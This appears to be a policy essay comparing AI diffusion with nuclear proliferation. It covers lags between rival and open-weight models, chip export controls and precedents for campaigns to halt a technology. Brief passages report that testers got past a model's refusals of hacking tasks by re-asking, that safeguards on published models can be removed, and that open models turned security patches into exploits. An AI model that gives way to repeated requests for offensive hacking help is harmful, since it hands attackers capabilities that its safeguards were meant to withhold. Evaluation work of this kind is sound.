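Few countries have nuclear weapons, partly because the explosive material is hard to make. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical, so separating the two takes a large and expensive plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls this separation, known as enrichment, the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to between 3.5% and 5%, while weapons makers usually want 90% or more. The other route is plutonium, which a country makes in a reactor and then extracts from highly radioactive spent fuel.

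The Manhattan Project spent more than 80% of its money on the plants that made fissile material and about 4% on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Soviet spies stole much of the design, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and plants.

IAEA inspectors plan their work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one bomb. The IAEA's figures, as published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, are 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that these amounts differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction, because they allow for losses in manufacturing. Some critics think the figures are far too high, and a paper from the Nonproliferation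 Policy Education Center repeats a proposal to cut them by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium or 3 kilograms of uranium-235. But even small amounts are hard to get. To obtain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, a country has to process at least 3.6 tonnes of natural uranium, and in practice much more, because no plant extracts all of it.

The table lists the first five countries to test an atomic bomb and their first tests of a two-stage hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one.

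| Country | First atomic test | Time since the previous country | First two-stage hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | | November 1952 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 years, 1 month | November 1955 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 3 years, 2 months | November 1957 |
| France | February 1960 | 7 years, 4 months | August 1968 |
| China | October 1964 | 4 years, 8 months | June 1967 |

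China went from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months, overtaking France. Weapons programmes can evidently move quickly once they have the fissile material and the scientists.

This slow spread gave campaigners time. When fallout alarmed the public in 1954, only three governments had the bomb, and the same three signed the test ban nine years later. France and China refused to sign and tested in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Even two more nuclear powers made the ban much less complete.

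Nuclear know-how has sometimes spread faster than governments wanted. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold designs and parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But buying the equipment was not enough for Libya, which gave up its programme in 2003 without having enriched any uranium for a bomb.

### A rival catching up with the frontier

People who say AI is spreading fast can mean that a rival country has caught up with the best models, that anyone can download a model as good as last year's best, or that an existing ability has become cheaper. These need different responses, but people easily confuse them because one model can be an example of all three. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, is Chinese, open-weight (its developer has published its trained parameters) and cheap.

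The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months (range 4 to 14). The Soviet Union got the bomb 49 months after the United States. The two delays are not quite comparable, because the Soviet Union had to match a single achievement, while Chinese companies are chasing a frontier that keeps moving.

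China is closer by other measures. Stanford University's AI Index said in 2026 that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7% in March (reported in Business Today, 2026). That could still be consistent with a gap of seven months, because a 2.7% lead may take a long time to close if test scores rise slowly near the top.

Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier also depend on the choice of tests. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on questions that developers could not have seen. It found the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months.

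In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American ones in a test of front-end coding, such as building web pages. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was much weaker at hacking. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, whereas the best American models did so in 20 on average. The assessment was preliminary and used few tests, but a country can catch up in one skill while remaining well behind in the one that most worries security officials.

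### Open-weight models catching up with last year's frontier

An open-weight model can spread without any government deciding to build it, because anyone with the hardware can run a copy. Several groups estimate how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. Epoch AI bases its estimate on its combined score, and its *Open-weight models* lists a separate estimate for hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares recent results with those from 2025. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka published the newest figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* in December 2026.

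| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

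The two general estimates suggest that the gap grew slightly, while AISI's suggest that it narrowed for hacking. Both changes are too small to be strong evidence of a trend. The measured gap also depends a lot on the test. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, but on a simulated attack on a company network it did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released.

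All these estimates compare an open model with past closed models, so they can't show when an open model will match today's best. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

Some of that ability has already spread. In July, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done so in earlier tests. The network had no active defenders, which made the attack easier than a real one. By October, according to Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

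### The same ability at a lower price

A model is more dangerous if anyone can afford to run it thousands of times. The price of a given level of ability has fallen very fast, though estimates of the rate vary widely. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reported that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold in under two years. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin et al., 2025) estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the task and the level of performance. The fastest declines were the most recent, so they may not last.

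These studies mostly track the price per token, a small piece of text. A model that writes out long reasoning uses more tokens on each task, so the cost per task can fall more slowly than the price per token.

Cost comparisons between individual models vary just as widely, and DeepSeek's price advantage depends on which American model it is compared with. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's expensive flagship, Opus 4.5, and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Opus cost about 45 times as much. CAISI compared the same DeepSeek model with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the test.

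The hardware needed to run AI at a given level of capability is also shrinking. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Campaigners who consider an AI skill dangerous should therefore expect it to reach ordinary computers, unless smaller models turn out to be unable to learn it.

### Whether chips are a chokepoint

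A chokepoint is an input that a technology requires and few can supply. Advanced chips are the best candidate in AI. Klyman and Piliero point out that both a nuclear explosion and a large language model require finite physical inputs, and that the United States and China have more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

A few companies control the supply of these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML that use light to print tiny circuits on silicon. If the governments of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands agreed to withhold chips or machines from a country, no other supplier could quickly replace them all.

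*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for using this leverage. It argues that computing power is detectable, excludable (suppliers can deny it to someone) and quantifiable. It also warns that better chips and training methods weaken controls over time, that some dangerous specialised models need little computing power, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. Computing power differs from uranium in these respects. A bomb needs a physical minimum of uranium-235, but nobody knows the minimum amount of computing needed for a dangerous AI system.

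A more basic difference is that every bomb contains its own uranium or plutonium, so a country that wants ten bombs needs about ten times as much. Chips are more like the enrichment plant, because once a developer has used them to train a model, it can copy the model at almost no cost. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would barely fit in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Chip controls can therefore do much more to stop someone from training a new model than from using a stolen or published one, although running a model for millions of customers would still take a great many chips.

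In June 2025, AI Frontiers published an article arguing that AI has no input that some countries can keep from others. It describes nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Chips don't qualify, it argues, because smugglers already get them into China and Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make their own. Export controls give governments a limited time, which they then have to decide how to use.

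Events since then support parts of both arguments. There are four main ways round chip controls.

- *Smuggling and renting.* Smugglers have taken many chips into China, and Chinese companies have also rented computers elsewhere in Asia without importing any. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late 2026 that the US government had tightened its rules on such rentals. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had reportedly delayed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips.
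- *Substitution.* DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. This takes time, and a weaker chip can still be useful if a developer has enough of them.
- *Efficiency.* If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a developer with a tenth of the computing power can train the same model about two years later.
- *Copying.* A developer can steal another company's weights, download published ones, or train its own model on the answers of a better one. This last method, known as distillation, needs no access to the weights. Several Chinese companies deny relying on it.

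A later model may need much less computing to match an earlier one. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored about the same as Grok 4, which xAI had released the previous July. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as much, though the Grok 4 figure is speculative. Efficiency gains of threefold a year would account for less than a twofold saving over those six months. The rest might come from distillation or from waste in Grok 4's training. If the estimates are even roughly right, Kimi K2.5 fell below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and far below California's.

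Sources still disagree about whether the tighter controls have put China further behind. Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap might grow to nine months. It noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a widely used index while Anthropic's best public model scored 65, though part of that difference came from a change in how the index was calculated. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed again, partly because the same Kimi model had beaten GPT-6 Astra on a financial research test.

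Governments can use chip controls to slow the training of new frontier models, at least for some years, so the AI Frontiers argument goes too far if it means that they can't use chips to slow anyone down. But chip controls are a poor way to stop the spread of models that already exist, and stopping spread is what controls on fissile material did best for nuclear weapons.

### Campaign time and diffusion time

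Suppose advocates start a two-year campaign for a law against a dangerous ability that has just appeared in a closed model. If open models lag closed ones by four months, anyone could download an equally capable model four months into the campaign. By the end, open models would match the closed models of month 20, and six four-month lags would have passed. The table applies the same measure to some past campaigns.

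| Campaign or law | From | To | Length in four-month lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | Fallout at Bikini, March 1954 | Treaty signed, August 1963 | 28 |
| Nuclear freeze | Forsberg's Call, April 1980 | House resolution, May 1983 | 9 |
| California's SB 53 | Veto of the earlier bill, September 2024 | Law takes effect, January 2026 | 4 |

California acted quickly by these standards, though it had already spent months on the bill that the governor vetoed. Lawmakers can also keep up better if they write rules for whichever model first reaches a certain ability instead of naming current models. Such rules stay useful when new models appear, though their definitions may need updating.

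Delay is harder to make up for with AI than with nuclear weapons. South Africa built six atomic bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. Nobody can withdraw a published AI model in the same way, because people may keep copies on private computers. They can also remove its safeguards, as UK AISI explains. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. If a campaign wins a ban after a model is published, the ban can stop reputable companies from offering the model but can't take copies away from criminals.

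If Anthropic or OpenAI kept a dangerous model private, other developers would probably have something similar within months. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have delayed the arrival of some of its abilities only briefly, although nobody outside the company knows how far ahead the model was.

However, others might catch up more slowly after a pause than the lag suggests. If Chinese and open-weight developers depend heavily on distillation, they learn partly from American models and would have nothing better to copy once the leaders stopped releasing better ones. Anthropic's defences against distillation partly test this. If its rivals fall well behind while they still have plenty of chips, advocates will have evidence that restraint at the frontier also slows the companies behind it.

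Even a lag of a few months can be useful. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before criminals get similar tools. This depends on companies giving defenders access and on defenders acting quickly. For example, a hospital that installs updates once a year will benefit little from a four-month warning.

### Four ways to respond

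| Response | What it could delay or reduce | How it could fail | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict training | New abilities | A developer elsewhere trains the model | Mainly the United States and China |
| Control chips | A rival's frontier training | Smuggling, domestic chips and better methods | The few countries that supply chips and machines |
| Restrict publication of weights | Free access to the most dangerous models | Another country's developer publishes an equal one | Every country with a developer near the frontier |
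| Build resilience | Harm from abilities that have already spread | Attackers adapt faster than defenders | Governments, software makers and ordinary organisations |

Of these measures, only restricting training could prevent a dangerous ability from being developed, so it suits people who fear losing control of AI. It is also the hardest to get adopted, because governments would have to act before anyone could demonstrate the ability. Chip controls are already in force, but the United States adopted them mainly to stay ahead of China. Supporting them may gain time for safety work, but it may also give China another reason to distrust American proposals for a joint halt.

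Restricting the publication of weights is a simpler request. A government could require tests only before a developer publishes a model above some level of ability. That would preserve many of the benefits that AISI lists, such as private hosting and independent safety research. But an American rule would not bind the Chinese developers behind most of the leading open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing cyber risks does not cover open models so far.

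Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents during the July attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because ransomware gangs can change tactics within a week and hospitals cannot adapt that quickly. He is probably right about hospitals, but they need better defences in any case, because withholding the next model will not protect them from models already in circulation.

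Resilience has a better reputation in AI than it had among nuclear campaigners. In the early 1980s, many of them opposed civil defence because plans for evacuating cities made a nuclear war sound survivable. A software company can prevent an AI-assisted attack by first fixing the flaw it would exploit, so AI advocates can support such work without claiming it solves the whole problem. Resilience would do much less against an AI system that people could not control.

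### Why a frontier campaign still has few targets

Advocates would have to restrain thousands of developers to stop the spread of last year's AI abilities, because the same ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Fewer developers can afford to reach the frontier, where training costs are rising. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027.

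A halt to frontier training would at first affect perhaps half a dozen American companies and a similar number in China. The American and Chinese governments could regulate nearly all of them, whereas nine governments now have nuclear weapons. Advocates who mainly fear a system more capable than any today can fairly say that the wide availability of older models is a separate problem.

The number of targets would grow if the halt lasted. Suppose a model at the limit costs $1 billion to train when the halt begins, and better methods cut that cost to a third every year. It would cost about $330 million after one year, $110 million after two and $37 million after three, which many more companies and some universities could afford. By then a dozen governments might each have a developer able to break the halt. Cheaper chips would speed this up, while controls on chips and limits on research into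 more efficient training would slow it down.

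## Precedents that match AI where nuclear weapons do not

A campaign to halt frontier training would have to restrain private companies with a profitable product, and could not point to a past catastrophe. Campaigners against nuclear weapons had neither difficulty, but other campaigns have had one or both. European protesters had no disaster to cite, yet they stopped nearly all planting of genetically modified (GM) crops. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators, although private companies made them. Opponents of geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) stopped an experiment before it began.

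### Harrison's comparison

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in AI protests, looked for cases like these in response to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Suleyman had argued in *The Coming Wave* that general-purpose technologies nearly always spread. He pointed out that the Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave way. Harrison replied that even a short delay to AI could be valuable. He also thought printing and electricity were the wrong comparisons, because individual inventors developed them, while a few very rich companies build frontier AI and the United States and China compete over it.

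Harrison compared technologies by what drives their development, such as profit or rivalry between states, and by why people want to restrain them. A technology can resemble AI in one respect but not the other. GM crops had strong commercial backing but little military importance. Stratospheric geoengineering raises fears of a future catastrophe, as AI does, but has almost no market.

He then estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of each outcome.

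| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Tougher British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, another geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
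| The nuclear arms treaties that followed Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are rough guesses. Harrison spent only two to four hours reading about most cases, and historians who have studied the freeze for years still disagree about Reagan. GM crops are the exception, since he spent 70 to 80 hours on them and surveyed six historians.

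A reader also found a mistake in Harrison's original definition, which subtracted the chance of restraint without protest from 100%, as if protest had made restraint certain. If Reagan had a 40% chance of turning to arms control without the freeze movement and a 70% chance with it, the movement added 30 percentage points, but the original formula would give 60. Harrison corrected the definition, but nobody can observe either probability, because the 1980s happened only once.

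Another reader objected that none of these technologies had companies that could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that politicians did not consider any of them uniquely important to national competitiveness. He thought AI was more like the railways. Harrison replied that German power companies had stood to gain about €73 billion from a 2010 law extending the life of their reactors, and the government reversed that decision a year later. This shows that companies can lose a political fight even when they have a large profit at stake, but €73 billion is small compared with the $2 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic in November 2026.

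The estimates for international agreements are among the lowest in the table. If they are roughly right, AI advocates should expect protest to do more to change one government's policy than to produce a treaty, though a lasting halt to frontier training probably needs one.

### GM crops in Europe

Scientists produced the first GM plant in the early 1980s, and for years the European public paid little attention. Then GM crops began arriving from America in 1996. Groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth wanted governments to stop approving them and supermarkets to stop selling food that contained them. Some activists blocked ships, and others destroyed crops in trial fields, often at night and without publicity, to make trials more expensive.

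The campaign succeeded quickly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, 51% to 81% in Greece and 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the EU had already approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other big European chains had followed by the spring of 1999. That June, five governments said they would block new approvals, starting an unofficial moratorium that lasted into the early 2000s. Field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

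The companies had a lot to lose. Worldwide sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Monsanto, the best-known producer, spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. In 2023, Harrison thought the biotech industry had probably outspent AI companies on lobbying, but the AI money in the 2026 elections has made that comparison out of date.

No GM crop had caused a disaster. An outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep moved opinion, though neither had anything to do with GM food. The outbreak had made Europeans distrust official assurances about what they ate. AI advocates may therefore not need a catastrophe, though they can't plan for an event like Dolly. Harrison advised building organisations beforehand, because European groups had been campaigning on GM crops since the 1980s and were ready when people started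 to listen.

The evidence that protest mattered is fairly good, partly because the same companies sold the same crops in the United States, where opposition was weaker. Farmers there now plant more than 70 million hectares of them, compared with about 0.1 million in Europe. But Europe also differed in having Green parties in several governments and in letting each country set some of its own rules. The supermarkets also acted after the first national bans, so their decisions reinforced a change that had already started.

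The scientific consensus is that approved GM foods are as safe as conventional ones, and Harrison himself agreed with a reader that Europe had over-regulated them. A critic of AI regulation can therefore fairly cite GM crops as a case where fear prevailed over evidence. AI campaigners can still learn from the anti-GM campaign's methods, but its victory doesn't show whether their own warnings are right.

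European shoppers also gave up very little, since GM soya made their food only slightly cheaper, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI every week. The moratorium did not stop the technology. Monsanto went on developing seeds for other markets, and European farmers still feed their animals imported GM soya. A similar ban on AI in Europe would protect Europeans from some uses, but would do little about loss of control of a model trained in California.

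### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, proposed that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody could see this happening. Environmental groups publicised the theory and asked the US government to ban CFCs in spray cans, which it mostly did in 1978. Manufacturers could switch to other propellants or sell pumps and roll-on sticks, so customers lost little.

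Progress then slowed until 1985, when British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments signed a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987, and it took effect in 1989 (*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2025). At first it required richer countries to halve their CFC use. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use.

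*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and economic arrangements that made it attractive to poorer countries. But the consensus was incomplete when governments signed in 1987, because scientists did not confirm that CFCs caused the ozone hole until the following year. Governments acted on a strong theory and an alarming measurement, which is encouraging for AI advocates because it suggests that a treaty need not wait for every expert to agree. However, governments could also start with a partial cut in CFCs and tighten it as the evidence improved.

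DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation for years, though they made up only about 2% of its sales. It began to support international limits in 1986, when it was well placed to sell replacements and would gain from a rule that also bound its competitors. The American government also had a strong reason to act whatever other countries did. It estimated that making the cuts alone would bring the country about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. If other countries joined, the benefits would rise to about $3.5 trillion.

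These incentives make it hard to say how much the campaigners contributed. Their role is clearest in the American spray-can ban, because they publicised the theory and asked for that specific rule. In Britain, Friends of the Earth later organised a boycott, and the aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation. This may have helped strengthen the protocol in 1990, but companies were also changing their minds because they could make money from substitutes. Scientists advising the US government from the inside probably mattered more, which is why Harrison's estimate for this stage is so low.

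AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell. They could keep selling existing models during a halt, but Anthropic depends on frontier AI far more than DuPont depended on CFCs. Most governments also expect to lose an advantage from a halt, whereas DuPont and Washington came to see a CFC ban as in their interest. AI advocates would change this calculation if they could convince the US government that losing control of AI would hurt Americans even if an American company won the race.

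Compliance with the protocol was also unusually easy to check. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Some of the air samples they used were collected as far away as Hawaii, whereas no sensor could detect a secret training run from that distance.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) uses the CFC phase-out as a precedent for a moratorium on advanced AI. It suggests that the United States and a few other countries could halt development at home and then build a treaty on those national bans. CFC regulation followed roughly this order, but nine years passed between the American spray-can ban and the treaty, which is a very long time at the pace of AI development since 2024.

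### Geoengineering experiments

Some scientists think planes or balloons could cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Unlike GM crops and CFCs, this technique resembles AI in that opponents tried to stop it before anyone used it on a large scale.

SCoPEx was a Harvard University project to study such particles from a balloon. Its researchers planned to test their equipment over northern Sweden in the summer of 2021, without releasing anything. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and several Swedish environmental groups called in an open letter for the project to be cancelled. They warned of catastrophic side effects and argued that the hope of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. About a month later, the Swedish company that was to launch the balloon pulled out, and Harvard's advisory committee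 put the test on hold. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

This result came within weeks of the letter requesting it, so the link is easier to believe than most. The British project SPICE shows why the order of events matters. Its researchers wanted to pump water through a long hose held up by a balloon. They postponed the test on 26 September 2011, before campaigners published an open letter against it later that day. More than 50 organisations eventually signed the letter. The researchers had expected opposition, so campaigners may still have influenced the delay. But when the lead scientist cancelled the test in 2012, he cited a conflict of interest created by a patent application.

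Both projects were small and had no customers waiting for a product, and universities and public funders care about their reputations. Harrison concluded that protest can greatly influence a technology at an early stage, particularly while universities control it. AI was probably at that stage in the early 2010s.

Campaigners made geoengineering unattractive to cautious academics, but private companies have been harder to deter. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur in Mexico. The Mexican government responded by banning such experiments, and the company moved its launches to the United States. In 2025 another start-up, Stardust, raised $60 million from investors to develop the technology.

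### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which critics call "killer robots", has already tried to apply the methods of arms control to AI. These weapons choose and attack targets after a person switches them on, without anyone approving each strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some of them do not use AI, and a frontier model can be dangerous without being a weapon, so the campaign only partly matches one against frontier AI.

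The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in London in April 2013. Lawfare describes it as a coalition of many organisations that want to ban autonomous weapons before they come into use. The campaign now calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and for limits on the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) places it alongside the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons as part of humanitarian disarmament, which tries to ban weapons because of the harm they do to people.

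That approach had worked before. Governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Campaigners against landmines started in the same UN forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any country can block a decision. They left after one failed review conference in 1996, and sympathetic governments negotiated a separate treaty within about a year. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* says campaigners against cluster munitions also left after a single attempt, while those working on autonomous weapons stayed for ten years and two review conferences.

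Efforts to regulate lethal autonomous weapons went quite well in 2026 until November. In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), and in October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules at a conference in November, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Countries agreed to spend two more years working out an instrument and left open whether it would be binding.

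UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue for a 14th year (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Both descriptions are accurate, because the campaign has won a definition and the support of most countries but no limit on the weapons.

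The campaign struggled partly because it copied a method designed for simpler objects. Anyone can recognise a landmine, and thousands of people had lost limbs to landmines. Autonomy, by contrast, is a way a weapon behaves, and an army can add it to a remote-controlled drone with new software. Campaigners against frontier AI have the same difficulty, because new software can turn a chatbot into an agent.

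Some observers suggest that the campaign could now leave the forum, but a treaty without the major powers has clear limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and five European countries that border Russia have recently left it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. *What Can We Learn from Past Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns?* (Bosheim, Løvold and Marsh, 2024) reports growing concern that this kind of campaigning is losing momentum.

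A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out nearly every developer it was meant to restrain. It might still have some force if the Netherlands joined, because ASML's machines are essential for making advanced chips. But the Dutch government would have to withhold the machines from American suppliers as well as Chinese ones, and nothing suggests that it is willing to.

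### How much the successes prove

Harrison chose cases in which people had restrained a technology, so they can't show how often campaigns succeed. Suppose protesters had opposed 60 profitable technologies and stopped six. Anyone who studied only those six would find that every campaign succeeded, although the true rate was one in ten.

There is also a bias in the other direction. As one reader told Harrison, a technology that protesters stop early may later look as if it never had a future. The Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, lost its government funding in 1971 after more than 30 groups lobbied against it. Harrison left it out because its costs and technical problems may have mattered more. He may be right, but people would probably say the same about any technology that opponents stopped at that stage.

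A fairer test is to compare each success with a similar failure. Europe restricted GM crops, while American farmers planted them widely. Governments phased out CFCs, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than 60% since 1990, despite decades of work by many of the same environmental groups. In the successful cases, people could do without the product or switch cheaply to a substitute, and no major power thought its security depended on it. Frontier AI is closer to the failures on both counts.

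Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the precedent of British abolitionism. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he says that slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and extremely costly to abolish, "And yet they did it anyway." Slavery is a better match for AI's commercial value than anything on Harrison's list. But 20 years passed between the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 and the ban on the slave trade, 60 times the four-month lag between closed and open models. Abolishing slavery itself took almost three more decades, and Parliament compensated the slave owners with £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The abolitionists were also opposing a cruelty that was already happening.

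AI may be worth even more to the people who want it than slavery was to the people who profited from it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that few, if any, past technologies could have raised economic output tenfold, so history offers little evidence about restraining one that might. AI has not done this yet, but investors and governments act partly on what they expect it to do, so a campaign has to overcome those expectations as well as companies' existing profits.

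None of these precedents combined AI's commercial value, military interest and speed. Each is most useful for one or two of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

| How AI differs from nuclear weapons | Most useful precedent | What it suggests | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe has happened | GM crops | Opinion can shift after a lesser or even unrelated event | Shoppers gave up very little |
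| The danger is hard to picture | CFCs | Scientists can explain an invisible process, and a striking image helps | Instruments could measure the damage |
| Many experts work for the developers | CFCs | University scientists can lead the warning | They could study the chemistry without DuPont's help |
| Private companies are the developers | CFCs | A company may accept a limit that also binds its rivals | DuPont had substitutes to sell |
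| The product is very valuable | Abolition of slavery | A campaign can defeat an industry central to the economy | It took decades and a huge payment |
| The demand is hard to define | Autonomous weapons | Most countries can agree on a definition based on what a system does | After 13 years there is still no binding rule |
| Compliance is hard to check | CFCs | Governments can start with a partial limit and tighten it | Air samples can reveal cheating |
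| Copies spread easily | GM crops | Large buyers can keep a product that reproduces itself out of a market | Development continued elsewhere |
| Restraint may have to come before use | Geoengineering | Early opposition can stop an experiment within weeks | The experiments were small and made no money |
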